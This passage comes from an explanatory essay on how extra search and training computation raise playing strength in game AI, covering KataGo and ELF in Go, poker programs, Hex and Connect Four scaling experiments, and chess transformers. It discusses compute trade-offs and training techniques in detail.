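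The rest of the decline occurs because search has less left to correct. More search helps only when it changes the move, and many changes late in a search are between moves of nearly equal value. lightvector reported in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that in mid-2021 KataGo preferred to open on one standard corner point at low playouts and on a neighbouring one at higher playouts. Such a change can take a lot of computation and hardly affect the result of the game.

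Serious mistakes can also survive a very long search, because the network that made them also guides the search. In KataGo's 2019 selection formula, a move that the search has not yet tried gets a bonus of 1.1 × P × √(total visits), where P is the probability the network's policy assigns to the move. If the leading move has an average value of 0.10 and the untried move has a provisional value of 0, the untried move needs a bonus of 0.10 to get its first visit (ignoring the leading move's own bonus, which is small by then). That takes about 8,300 total visits if P is 1 in 1,000, and about 830,000 if P is 1 in 10,000, so a tenfold drop in probability means a hundredfold increase in the search needed. lightvector says that sometimes the move KataGo is missing lies deeper in the line, which gets fewer visits.

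No amount of search can improve on perfect play. The frequent draws among top programs on the 9×9 board suggest that they are already close to perfect play there. Nobody knows how far programs are from it on the full-size board.

### Search is itself an algorithm

AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo is due partly to computation and partly to the procedure that turns more evaluations into better moves. A raw network cannot use extra time without such a procedure, and some procedures work much better than others.

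The 2016 AlphaGo tests show how much playing strength can differ on one machine with five seconds per move. AlphaGo judged positions with a value network and with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. Its rating was 2,177 Elo with only the value network and 2,416 with only rollouts. Averaging the two raised it to 2,890, a gain of 474 Elo over rollouts alone and more than the team got from adding 168 GPUs. Without the policy network to narrow down the moves, the combined version dropped to 2,077.

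These comparisons include some training compute, because the networks had to be trained first. KataGo's release history has a better set of examples, in which the developers changed the search and left the network alone. KataGo's *Releases* gives their estimates for two versions:

| Change | Gain in Elo | Compute-equivalent gain at 250 Elo per doubling | At 150 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
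| Version 1.9.0 (2021), search changes | about 75 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Version 1.11.0 (2022), graph search | 0 to nearly 100 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Version 1.11.0, better parameters | 15 to 40 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

The 2021 figure compares versions 1.9.0 and 1.8.2 with the same recent networks. The developers thought that about half of it might carry over to older or smaller networks but had not tested this.

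Graph search avoids duplicated work. In Go, different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position. A search tree stores and searches a separate copy of that position for each order, whereas a graph stores it once and shares the result. The program must account for ko, a rule that forbids certain repetitions, because it can make a move legal after one order and illegal after another. The benefit varies widely with the hardware, the number of threads and the length of the search, and some set-ups gain nothing.

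If the gains from the three changes add up, they are worth 90 to 215 Elo, or 1.3 to 2.7 times as much computation per move. That is a useful improvement for less than a year's work on a program that was already very strong, but one or two doublings in graphics card speed could match it. The figures are the developers' rough estimates, worded as "might be somewhere around" 75.

An earlier change, made in version 1.3 near the start of KataGo's 2020 run, helped mainly in long searches. KataGo had been exploring too little in large searches, so the change replaced the fixed exploration constant in the selection formula with one that grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. KataGo's *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation* puts the gain at perhaps close to 100 Elo at around 20,000 visits, with the differences mostly starting above 3,000 playouts. At 150 to 250 Elo per doubling,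 this would be equivalent to multiplying computation by 1.3 to 1.6. But that rate comes from searches of several hundred playouts. If a doubling at 20,000 visits adds only 75 Elo, the same improvement is equivalent to a factor of 2.5. A fixed Elo gain from a better algorithm therefore replaces more computation when each doubling adds less Elo.

Faster code can add even more strength than a better search rule. Version 1.9.0 also reduced the time that threads spend waiting for each other, which in the extreme case might more than double the speed of a machine with several high-end GPUs. By the site's rule of thumb, that speedup would add at least 150 to 250 Elo at equal time, two or three times the gain from the release's search changes. The real gain is probably smaller, because such a machine already searches a great deal per move. On an ordinary computer with one modest GPU, the gain may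 be close to zero.

### Poker

Search is harder to use in poker than in Go or chess because poker players can't see the whole position. Poker therefore tests whether search also helps in other kinds of games.

Noam Brown, who built leading poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, describes the early computer poker competitions as contests in scaling up models, which were strategies computed before play. Developers grouped similar situations to make the game small enough to compute a strategy for, and larger models could use finer groupings. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the forced bets) per 100 hands over 80,000 hands.

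Brown then tested how much search would help in a medium-sized version of poker, not the full game that professionals play. He measured exploitability, the average amount a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it and plays the best possible reply. In a talk about this work, he said that search cut exploitability by a factor of about seven, and that a model without search would have needed about 100,000 times as many parameters to do as well. He had scaled his models up by about a factor of 100 during the first years of his doctorate. Slides for Stanford's CS224R course (2026) show the scaling comparison and credit it to a 2017 paper by Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm.

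Brown got the factor of 100,000 by extending a trend line far beyond the models he had trained, and it is very sensitive to the slope of that line. If exploitability falls by a constant percentage each time the model grows tenfold, that percentage has to be 32% for 100,000-fold growth to reduce exploitability by a factor of seven. If it were 44%, a model about 2,300 times larger would be enough. The estimate also leaves out the computation that search uses during play, so it isn't a net saving in computation. It is good evidence that search helped far more than any increase in model size that would have been practical for Brown, but the number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

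The later matches against professionals fit this reading. In January 2017 the group's next program, Libratus, beat four of the best players of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* reports that its training took 3 million core hours and cost about $100,000, and it ran on 1,200 CPU cores. Two years later Pluribus, running on 28 cores after less than $150 of training, beat top professionals at the six-player game. The two programs played different games, so a compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated from these figures, but hardware clearly doesn't explain the progress from one to the other.

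Better search methods explain some of the added strength. The search used in chess doesn't work in poker, because a poker position has no fixed value. Brown illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves are worth zero on average, so a program that looks one move ahead can't use those values to find the right mix. It might play rock 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, and an opponent who notices will switch to paper and win an average of 0.6 points a game.

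*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* describes a search method that Pluribus also used. At the point where the search stops looking ahead, the opponent can choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, so the program has to find a move that works well against all of them. A two-player program using this method on a 4-core CPU with 16 GB of memory defeated two earlier top programs. According to the paper, developing a program that strong would previously have taken a supercomputer.

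### Language models that search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepMind's tests of search with language models. The researchers trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, using the architecture of Google's Gemini models, on written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. The model was trained only on games, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position as text, it lists moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from existing game engines, including Stockfish for chess. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so in every game but Hex the search needed no separate program to keep track of the board.

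The team used this model as the evaluator in a Monte Carlo tree search and varied the number of simulations per move. Each column below has its own scale, on which a basic tree search with random playouts is zero:

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
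| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

More search helped in all four games. Beyond 100 simulations, each doubling added about 50 to 70 Elo, much less than in Go. In chess, draws compress ratings, which may explain some of the difference. The first 100 simulations added only 68 Elo in chess, perhaps because the model had learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which already contain the results of a search. In Connect Four and Hex, the gain from the first 100 simulations looks larger than it was, because the players without search used a cruder way of reading the model's estimates, which lowered ratings by 50 Elo in chess.

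At 2,000 simulations, the model was about as strong as Stockfish playing with two seconds per move at the second-highest of its 20 or so skill levels, and 283 Elo below Stockfish at full strength. This comparison doesn't account for how much computation each player used. Schultz and colleagues warn that their searching players were too slow for the time limits of blitz chess, the format on which they based their conversion to a public rating scale.

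The team also trained a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison with Brown's poker estimate. The larger model, 2.7 times the size, was 58 Elo stronger in chess without search. If every further 2.7-fold increase in size added another 58 Elo, a model would have to be more than 300 times as large to gain the 340 Elo that 2,000 simulations per move added. This estimate is even less reliable than Brown's because it extrapolates from just two models, which also differed in how long they trained. Like Brown's, though, it suggests that search can add as much strength as a very large increase in model size.

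In a second experiment, which the team called internal search, the model ran the search itself, without an outside program. The team trained it further on search trees written out as text, until it could write its own tree and then choose a move. In one example, the model first rated a queen move best, then searched a step further along its three best lines and found the only winning move. Its chess rating rose as the team allowed wider and deeper trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions.

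Internal search resembles reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, more closely than external search does. OpenAI's o1 was the first of these models, and DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed soon after, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Applying the board-game results to such models is difficult because Schultz and colleagues used strong engines to label millions of positions with a chance of winning. No such engine exists for general conversation, and they call it an open question how to build a good value function there.

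## How much strength does extra training computation add?

Training changes the network, so it helps with every later move, whereas search improves one move at a time and the program discards most of the result after moving. Measuring the benefit of more training takes a lot of compute because each data point requires another trained network, and most researchers who have tried it used small games and small networks. In their experiments, ten times as much training compute added about 150 to 500 Elo.

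### Two hundred networks for Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose the game partly because the board size is easy to vary. Using AlphaZero's method, he trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest size that an existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each pair for the same board size play 1,024 games, about 700 million games in all. To measure the ratings relative to perfect play, he matched the best snapshots against MoHex, which they equalled. The training took about 500 hours of GPU time in total.

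Each network's rating stayed near random play, climbed, and then levelled off. Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached at each amount of training compute to form a frontier. On the rising part of this frontier, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo, whatever the board size. Each step up in board size, such as from 7×7 to 8×8, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Frontiers fitted to small boards predicted those for larger boards, and the predictions improved quickly as he added more board sizes to the fit.

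By the parameters he fitted, the gap between random and perfect play widens by 270 Elo with each step in board size, but he writes 500. The 500 looks wrong, since 270 agrees better with the 2,000-point gap he reports for the 9×9 board.

The gain of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute applies when the developer also picks the best network size and training length for the new amount of compute. Training the same network for ten times as long may add nothing if the network has already levelled off. The figure also comes from games in which every network searched 64 positions per move, so some of the gain came with the extra inference compute that larger networks use.

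### Does twice the compute win two thirds of the games?

Jones summarizes his result as a rule that a program needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the games. At the measured slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds 500 × log₁₀(2) = 150 Elo, which the Elo formula converts to an expected score of 70%. A score of two thirds corresponds to a lead of only 120 Elo. The difference grows with the compute ratio. If one side has 100 times the compute, the weaker side would win about one game in 300 according to the measured slope and one in 100 according to the rule.

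A toy model that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones predicts the two-thirds win rate. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two times in three. If A draws k times as many numbers as B, A wins with probability k / (k + 1). Those odds of k to 1 correspond to an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(k), or 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

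Jones wondered whether Hex programs work in a similar way, with a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to compute, but on the evidence he had, he called the match serendipity. His measured slope is steeper than the model's, and it rose to 600 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute when he rated every snapshot only by its games against one top program. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents built on language models, uses the toy model's 400 Elo as a reference line because independent repeated attempts gain exactly that much from ten times the compute. By that standard, training in Hex uses extra compute more efficiently than repeated attempts do.

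### Exchanging training for search

The same snapshots can play with more or less search. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move and looked for combinations of training and search that gave equal strength. With ten times the training compute, a system needed only about one-fifteenth of the inference compute to play equally well.

Suppose one network takes 1 million units of computation to train and needs 15 units of search per move, while another takes 10 million units to train and plays equally well with 1 unit of search per move. The second network uses 9 million more units in training but 14 fewer on each move, so its total computation is lower after about 643,000 moves. A program with thousands of users will soon pass that number, but a team preparing for a single match would do better to use the extra computation for search.

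Training can replace search because a network trained on search results needs less search of its own. Jones had expected search to require much less computation than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. This is also why the two budgets trade in proportion rather than unit for unit. In the example, 9 million units of training replace 14 units of search on any one move.

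Extra training can replace search only until the program evaluates one position per move. A program that searches 512 positions per move could cut that to about 34 with ten times the training and to two or three with a hundred times. Another tenfold increase would save only one or two more positions. If ten times the training and 15 times the search each add 500 Elo, doubling the search adds about 130, slightly below KataGo's rule of thumb of 150 to 250.

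Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment for the research institute Epoch AI. The amount of inference compute that extra training replaced depended on how strong the programs were. Ten times the training compute replaced about 40 times the inference compute among weak programs, while among strong ones it took 40 times the training compute to replace about 13 times the inference compute. Within 500 Elo of perfect play, larger networks could not close the gap without more search, and at perfect play the trade-off between training and inference disappeared. Jones's factor of 15 therefore falls between the rates for weak and strong programs and won't hold for every pair of programs.

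They also estimated how far developers can trade training against inference in other systems, counting only the range where the exchange rate is better than 6 to 1:

| Method | Largest factor in training compute | Largest factor in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the amount of search (Hex) | 40 | 40 |
| Training a smaller language model on more text | 16 | 5 |
| Removing unimportant weights from an image network | about 10 | about 10 |
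| Sampling many computer programs, with few submissions allowed | 10 | 28 |
| Sampling many computer programs, with unlimited automatic checks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the least reliable, because Villalobos and Atkinson extended their fit to twice the range of the data. It also describes an unusual kind of task, in which a computer can recognise a correct answer with little computation. A Go program can't check that a move is correct without playing out the rest of the game.

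Their estimates predate reasoning models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two groups of these models on a set of difficult science questions. Those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to reach the score that the others reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. The closeness of 14 to Jones's 15 is probably a coincidence. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, since a smaller model usually uses less computation per token.

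### A chess network that learned from a search

Developers can also pay for the search in advance. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, describe how a DeepMind team trained transformers to copy Stockfish's judgement of chess moves. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds. The finished networks look at each legal move once, about 30 evaluations per turn, and never look further ahead. The team then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players:

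| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2,470 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 |

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against humans in online blitz games. It still finished 412 points behind its teacher. Growing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, but doubling its size from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require a better architecture or better training instead of a larger network.

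The training data contained 15.3 billion move evaluations, which would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days, or 24 years. This counts as training compute, although it is separate from the compute used to train the transformer itself. The network was trained on the results of Stockfish's searches, although it is "searchless" during play. The evaluations covered about 530 million positions, so Stockfish could have used the same computing time to choose 530 million moves. At 40 moves a game, the transformer would have to play more than 13 million games before producing the data took less computing time than using Stockfish directly, even if the transformer's own training and play took none.

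### How large should the network be?

A larger network can learn more, but it generates fewer self-play games for the same compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the best compromise in two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained simple networks, with layers of 4 to 256 neurons, six times each from different random starting weights. All programs searched 300 positions per move.

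Elo again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until the programs approached perfect play. Neumann and Gros express this as a power law. If γ is a player's strength, defined so that the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths, then Elo = 400 × log₁₀(γ). A constant Elo gain for every tenfold increase in compute C therefore means that γ is proportional to C^α, where α is the gain divided by 400. They found the same kind of law for network size when compute was plentiful. Their exponents convert to Elo as follows, with Jones's result for comparison and the African board game Oware, which they also tested:

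| Game | Exponent for compute | Elo per tenfold compute | Score with twice the compute | Elo per tenfold network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 500 | 70% | – |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 352 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 348 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% | 300 |

The Oware figures are probably too low, because training did not run long enough and the largest networks learned badly. In Connect Four and Pentago, where training went well, a system trained with twice its opponent's compute wins only 59% of games, well below two thirds.

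The two laws together give the best network size for a compute budget. In Connect Four, strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, so the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times as large and use the rest for about 2.4 times as many self-play positions. This assumes that the best network for each budget reaches about the same fraction of its eventual strength, and the sizes of the best networks fitted the prediction well. These networks were still improving when their budgets ran out, so training a network until it stops improving is a poor use of compute.

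Neumann and Gros extended the line to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero and found that both used far smaller networks than it predicts. If the law holds for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have built stronger programs with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times as large. They caution that these games are much bigger than the ones they studied and that DeepMind used convolutional networks. DeepMind's training curves end in long, nearly flat stretches, which fits the suggestion that the networks were too small. The exponents from Oware imply a much smaller shortfall in network size.

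Even if Neumann and Gros are right, the larger networks might have lost under DeepMind's match conditions. In equal time, a network 100 times as large gets about a hundredth of the visits, or 6.6 fewer doublings of search. At 150 Elo per doubling, it loses about 1,000 Elo from the shorter search and, at Connect Four's rate, gains only about 700 from its size. If the search is already so long that each doubling adds 50 Elo, the loss is only about 330 and the larger network wins. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that smaller networks take less compute to run. When they gave all their Connect Four programs the same inference compute, strength rose with size at first, but the trend broke down for the largest networks. With more time to search, the trend continued to larger sizes before breaking down.

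Newer results do not fit a single rule for network size. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained DeepMind agents without search on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The best network size grew only 2.7-fold when compute grew tenfold. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers models of 10 sizes that learned chess from existing data under 11 training budgets. The best models were smaller, and trained on more data, than a common rule for language models recommends, though the difference shrank as budgets grew.

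### When larger networks play worse

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) later looked for the reason behind the power laws, and their answer also explains some of the failures. They counted how often each position occurs in self-play and found that the counts follow Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies. Under this law, the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1.

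The law follows from the way games branch. Suppose every position has ten legal moves and players choose at random. The starting position appears in every game, each position after the first move appears in a tenth of games, and each position after the second move appears in a hundredth. There are a hundred positions after the second move, so a position ranked around 100th by frequency appears about a hundredth as often as the starting position, which ranks first.

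The quantization model, a theory of language models, connects such frequencies to scaling. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Larger networks can learn more skills, but each additional skill is needed less often and helps less. Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four networks did evaluate common positions more accurately than rare ones. This is surprising because the rare positions mostly come late in the game, when a conventional search program can solve them much faster. When they varied the randomness of the programs' moves, which changes how often positions occur, the exponent for network size changed too.

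The theory fits only loosely, however. Its formula predicts improvement with network size only if α is greater than 1, but the measured values are between 0.8 and 1.0. Neumann and Gros use positions as a stand-in for skills, which nobody knows how to identify directly, and they say a full theory is still missing.

In Oware and Checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players in both games capture pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same small set of positions, and these endings are among the most common positions in the training data. The largest Oware networks evaluated endings better than smaller networks did, but openings worse. During training, the largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Losing accuracy in the openings hurt play more than gaining it in the endings helped, because search can easily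 solve the endings, while the openings decide many games. The evidence is weaker for Checkers, where the endings are harder to separate in the data. Go and chess games don't converge on a few endings, so their networks may not have this problem.

The training procedure probably contributed to the decline. In 2022, Neumann and Gros saw large networks fail in another toy problem. The failure went away when they restored AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network beat the old one before replacing it. In the Zipf paper, Oware networks trained with different settings also reached higher ratings than the ones that declined. The choice of training positions matters too. Neumann and Gros cite a test in which Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformers solved more puzzles when every position was equally likely to appear in training than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games.

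Zheng and colleagues found that the ranking of two networks in Craftax temporarily reversed as training compute increased. The larger network led at a small budget, fell behind the smaller one at three times that budget, and led again at ten times. They believe the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon in the middle stage. Replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, and the smaller network had seen more of the game for the same compute.

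### From small networks to full-size programs

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a law fitted to smaller runs also holds for larger ones by forecasting the larger runs' strength and then comparing the forecasts with the results. They converted single-player scores into Elo by having two agents play the same 1,024 levels and counting the higher score on each as a win. Ten times the compute added 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The forecasts were off by about 40 points for a run with ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit. For a run with a hundred times the compute, they were about 80 points too high in both games. For the network sizes that the law recommended, the last tenfold increase added 210 Elo in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law holds for all games.

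Full-size programs lie much further outside the measured range. Jones reached perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board with a network of 500,000 parameters. ELF OpenGo's network has about 20 million parameters and needs some 4,000 times as much computation per evaluation. Strength in small games also has a known ceiling, which is perfect play. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that where the best strategy is unknown, strength might keep growing without limit, depending on the game and on how often it ends in a draw.

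A recent chess project reached a limit of its training method well short of perfect play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network of 6.3 million parameters trained from scratch in two and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, measured against versions of Stockfish with fixed search limits. Its developers expect only modest gains from more of the same training. To improve it substantially, they want to try larger networks, deeper search during self-play and changes in how the network reuses old games. Some of these changes also require more compute, so the developers would need to change the method to make good use of extra compute.

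The design of the scaling experiments limits what they can prove about rival programs. Jones, and later Neumann and Gros, used the same code and kind of network within each experiment and varied little besides network size and length of training, so compute explains most of the differences between their networks. This is strong evidence that, within one method, compute adds strength at a steady rate. The six repeated runs in Connect Four and Pentago also support a narrow version of the convergence claim, since averaging over them hardly changed the compute exponents. But KataGo and Leela Zero differ in their training targets, inputs and data, and neither experiment measured the effect of such differences.

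It is also unclear which slope to use for them. In 2020 KataGo was very roughly 500 Elo ahead of Leela Zero at equal visits. That lead corresponds to ten times the training compute at the Hex rate and about 190 times at the Connect Four rate. Neumann and Gros don't know why the rates differ so much. They suggest the games themselves or the depth of the networks as causes, but tuning may also matter. Neumann and Gros left most settings at their defaults, while Jones adjusted his, including a search constant that he set to 1/16 instead of the usual 2. In language modelling, researchers had to correct early scaling exponents after improving the learning-rate schedule. If tuning has a similar effect in games, the Elo gained from each tenfold increase in compute depends partly on the quality of the algorithm.

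## How much training computation have better training methods saved?

In 2019 KataGo slightly surpassed ELF OpenGo with a network of the same size and about one-fiftieth of the training compute. If strength in Go grows with training compute as fast as it did in the Hex experiments, at 500 Elo for every tenfold increase, training with so much less compute should have left KataGo about 850 Elo behind. At the slower Connect Four rate, it should have been about 370 Elo behind. KataGo's training methods therefore made up for a roughly fiftyfold difference in compute.

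### Rebuilding the factor of 50

Wu trained KataGo for 19 days on an average of about 27 V100s, a type of data-centre GPU. That is 513 GPU-days, or 1.4 GPU-years. Tian and colleagues list 2,000 V100s for ELF's self-play and another 8 for updating its network. The run lasted about 16 days, but the team took its final network from a point 86% of the way through, so Wu counts 13 to 14 days. ELF's total is therefore about 27,000 GPU-days, or 74 GPU-years, 53 times KataGo's.

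GPU-years depend partly on how well the code keeps the GPUs busy, so Wu made a second comparison using the estimated number of network evaluations during self-play, each weighted by the size of the network. This also gave a factor of about 50, so faster code can't be the main explanation. The estimate for ELF is rough. Wu multiplied the average game length in ELF's public data by 1,600 playouts per move, then subtracted 20% for positions that ELF didn't need to evaluate again.

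ELF's total also includes training that may have been unnecessary. Tian and colleagues judged that 250,000 training steps at each of the three learning rates, or 750,000 in total instead of 1.29 million, could have given similar strength. That would reduce ELF's training computation to about 43 GPU-years and KataGo's advantage to a factor of about 30.

Leela Zero has no total in GPU-years, so Wu relied on estimated evaluations alone and put KataGo's advantage at a factor of about 10. Where training data was no longer online, he had to estimate the missing computation. The factor is probably too low, because the ratings were at equal visits, which favoured Leela Zero's larger networks, and because Wu didn't count the computation behind the ELF games that Leela Zero learned from. However, bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, which raises the factor. AlphaZero's main Go run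 took about 41 TPU-years, but AlphaZero used different chips and never played KataGo, so a similar factor can't be calculated.

### The techniques

A self-play game produces one result but a hundred or more moves, so the value output has much less to learn from than the policy output. Shorter searches would produce more games for the same computation, but the policy learns only from searches long enough to improve on the network's first guess. Wu therefore varied the search size at random within each game. On a quarter of turns KataGo searched 600 positions and saved the turn for training. On the rest it searched 100 positions and saved nothing. This reduced the average search from 600 positions to 225, so KataGo could play 2.7 times as many games with the same computation, while the number of long searches fell by only a third. After two days Wu raised the two sizes to 1,000 and 200.

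Another technique changes how the program explores. The random noise that AlphaZero adds at the root sometimes leads the search to a good move that looks bad after one visit, and the search then drops it. KataGo requires every move that has had a visit to get at least

√(2 × P × total visits)

visits, where P is the move's probability after the noise. In a 600-visit search, a move with a probability of 1% needs √12 = 3.5, so it gets at least four. Most of these moves really are bad, and AlphaZero would have trained its policy to predict the visits wasted on them. KataGo subtracts the forced visits before training unless the search found that the move deserved them. Wu calls this policy target pruning.

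Global pooling is the only major architectural change on Wu's list. In two or three blocks, KataGo's network computes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board and makes them available at every point. Without this, information would take 18 layers to cross the board. Global pooling helps in a ko fight, for example, where the right move in one corner depends on the threats in the other corners.

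The remaining techniques give the network more to learn from. It predicts the opponent's next move, the final score and the owner of each of the board's 361 points, so each game provides far more feedback than the result alone. Wu also gave the network some facts about Go as inputs, including which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long forced sequence that runs diagonally across the board. Human beginners learn ladders quickly, but ELF, which had no such input, still misplayed them late in training, even with 6,400 playouts per move.

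To measure each technique, Wu trained versions of KataGo without it for about two days. The compute factor below indicates how much more computation the reduced version needed than the full version to reach the same rating:

| Technique removed | Elo lost | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search sizes | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
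| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to 9.1. The first four techniques, which would also work in other games, contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that rely on the rules of Go contribute 2.6. Divided another way, the total is a factor of 1.6 from architecture and 5.7 from everything else.

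The product, 9.1, is only an estimate because Wu removed the techniques one at a time, never all together. If two techniques fix the same weakness, removing either one has little effect, so the product is too low. If one technique works only with another, the product counts part of the benefit twice. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

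### From 9 to 50

A product of 9.1 leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Part of it may come from search size. ELF searched 1,600 positions on every move of self-play, but Wu tested fixed sizes only up to 600, so his experiments don't measure how much KataGo saved by searching less than ELF.

KataGo also saved computation by starting with small networks. About 60% of its self-play games came from networks smaller than the final one. By Wu's measure of computation per evaluation, generating the same number of training positions with the full-size network would have taken roughly 1.5 times as much. Some of ELF's training steps may have been unnecessary, which would account for another factor of 1.7.

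Wu attributes some of the remainder to infrastructure and implementation. He didn't have the thousands of GPUs needed to test this, but an experiment by Tian and colleagues suggests that the effect can be large. They trained two small networks for 12 hours each, one on AlphaGo Zero's schedule and the other on AlphaZero's. On AlphaGo Zero's schedule, the machines generating games threw away unfinished games whenever a new network arrived, and the training machine waited until enough new games were ready. AlphaZero's schedule kept all the machines working without these interruptions, and the network trained on it beat the other 100–0 as a result. A player would need to win about 97% of its games, a lead of 600 Elo, to have even a 5% chance of such a score.

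### Later improvements to KataGo

The 2020 run overtook the 2019 run in about two weeks, and KataGo's developers estimate that it learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently. This gain is much smaller than the factor of 50, but it was made over methods that Wu had already improved.

The whole 2020 run used 28 GPUs for two weeks, 36 until day 38 and 46 until day 157, or about 18 GPU-years in total. That is 13 times the 2019 total but only a quarter of ELF's. The final 20-block network was more than 700 Elo stronger than its 2019 counterpart. If the Hex rate holds, 13 times the computation would add about 560 Elo and the better methods another 90 to 150. The sum is close to the measured gain, but this may be a coincidence because the rate comes from a different game. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the progress between the two runs came from additional computation, whereas the comparison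 with ELF mostly reflects methods.

A small network can also get stronger by learning from a larger network's games. In the 2020 run, the 15-block network had a rating of 512 when a larger one took over self-play. The developers kept training the smaller network on the newer games, and its rating rose to 935. This was slightly higher than the rating of the final 20-block network of 2019, which needs more than twice as much computation per evaluation. However, the larger networks first had to use computation to generate those games.

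In March 2026, a ZhiziGo-sponsored researcher released a network trained with a new optimizer, mostly on existing KataGo games. Self-play takes up most of the hardware in these projects. It used 24 of KataGo's 28 GPUs for most of the 2019 run and 2,000 of ELF's 2,008, and Facebook gave this heavy hardware use as a reason for publishing ELF's games. Someone who retrains on existing games therefore avoids most of the usual computation.

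KataGo's site describes the new network as strong but doesn't state how much computation was used to train it or compare it with a network trained on the same games with the old optimizer. The benefit therefore can't be expressed as a factor of computation saved. Still, the network shows that KataGo's own training had not extracted everything useful from its games.

Choosing different training positions can help too. In 2023 Wu took one of KataGo's main networks and trained it further on 9×9 games for several months, using three personal GPUs. Many of the games started from positions that KataGo had misjudged, or from match games in which one version of KataGo had beaten another. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that the resulting network was sometimes as much as 200 Elo stronger on 9×9 in fast games with a few hundred playouts per move.

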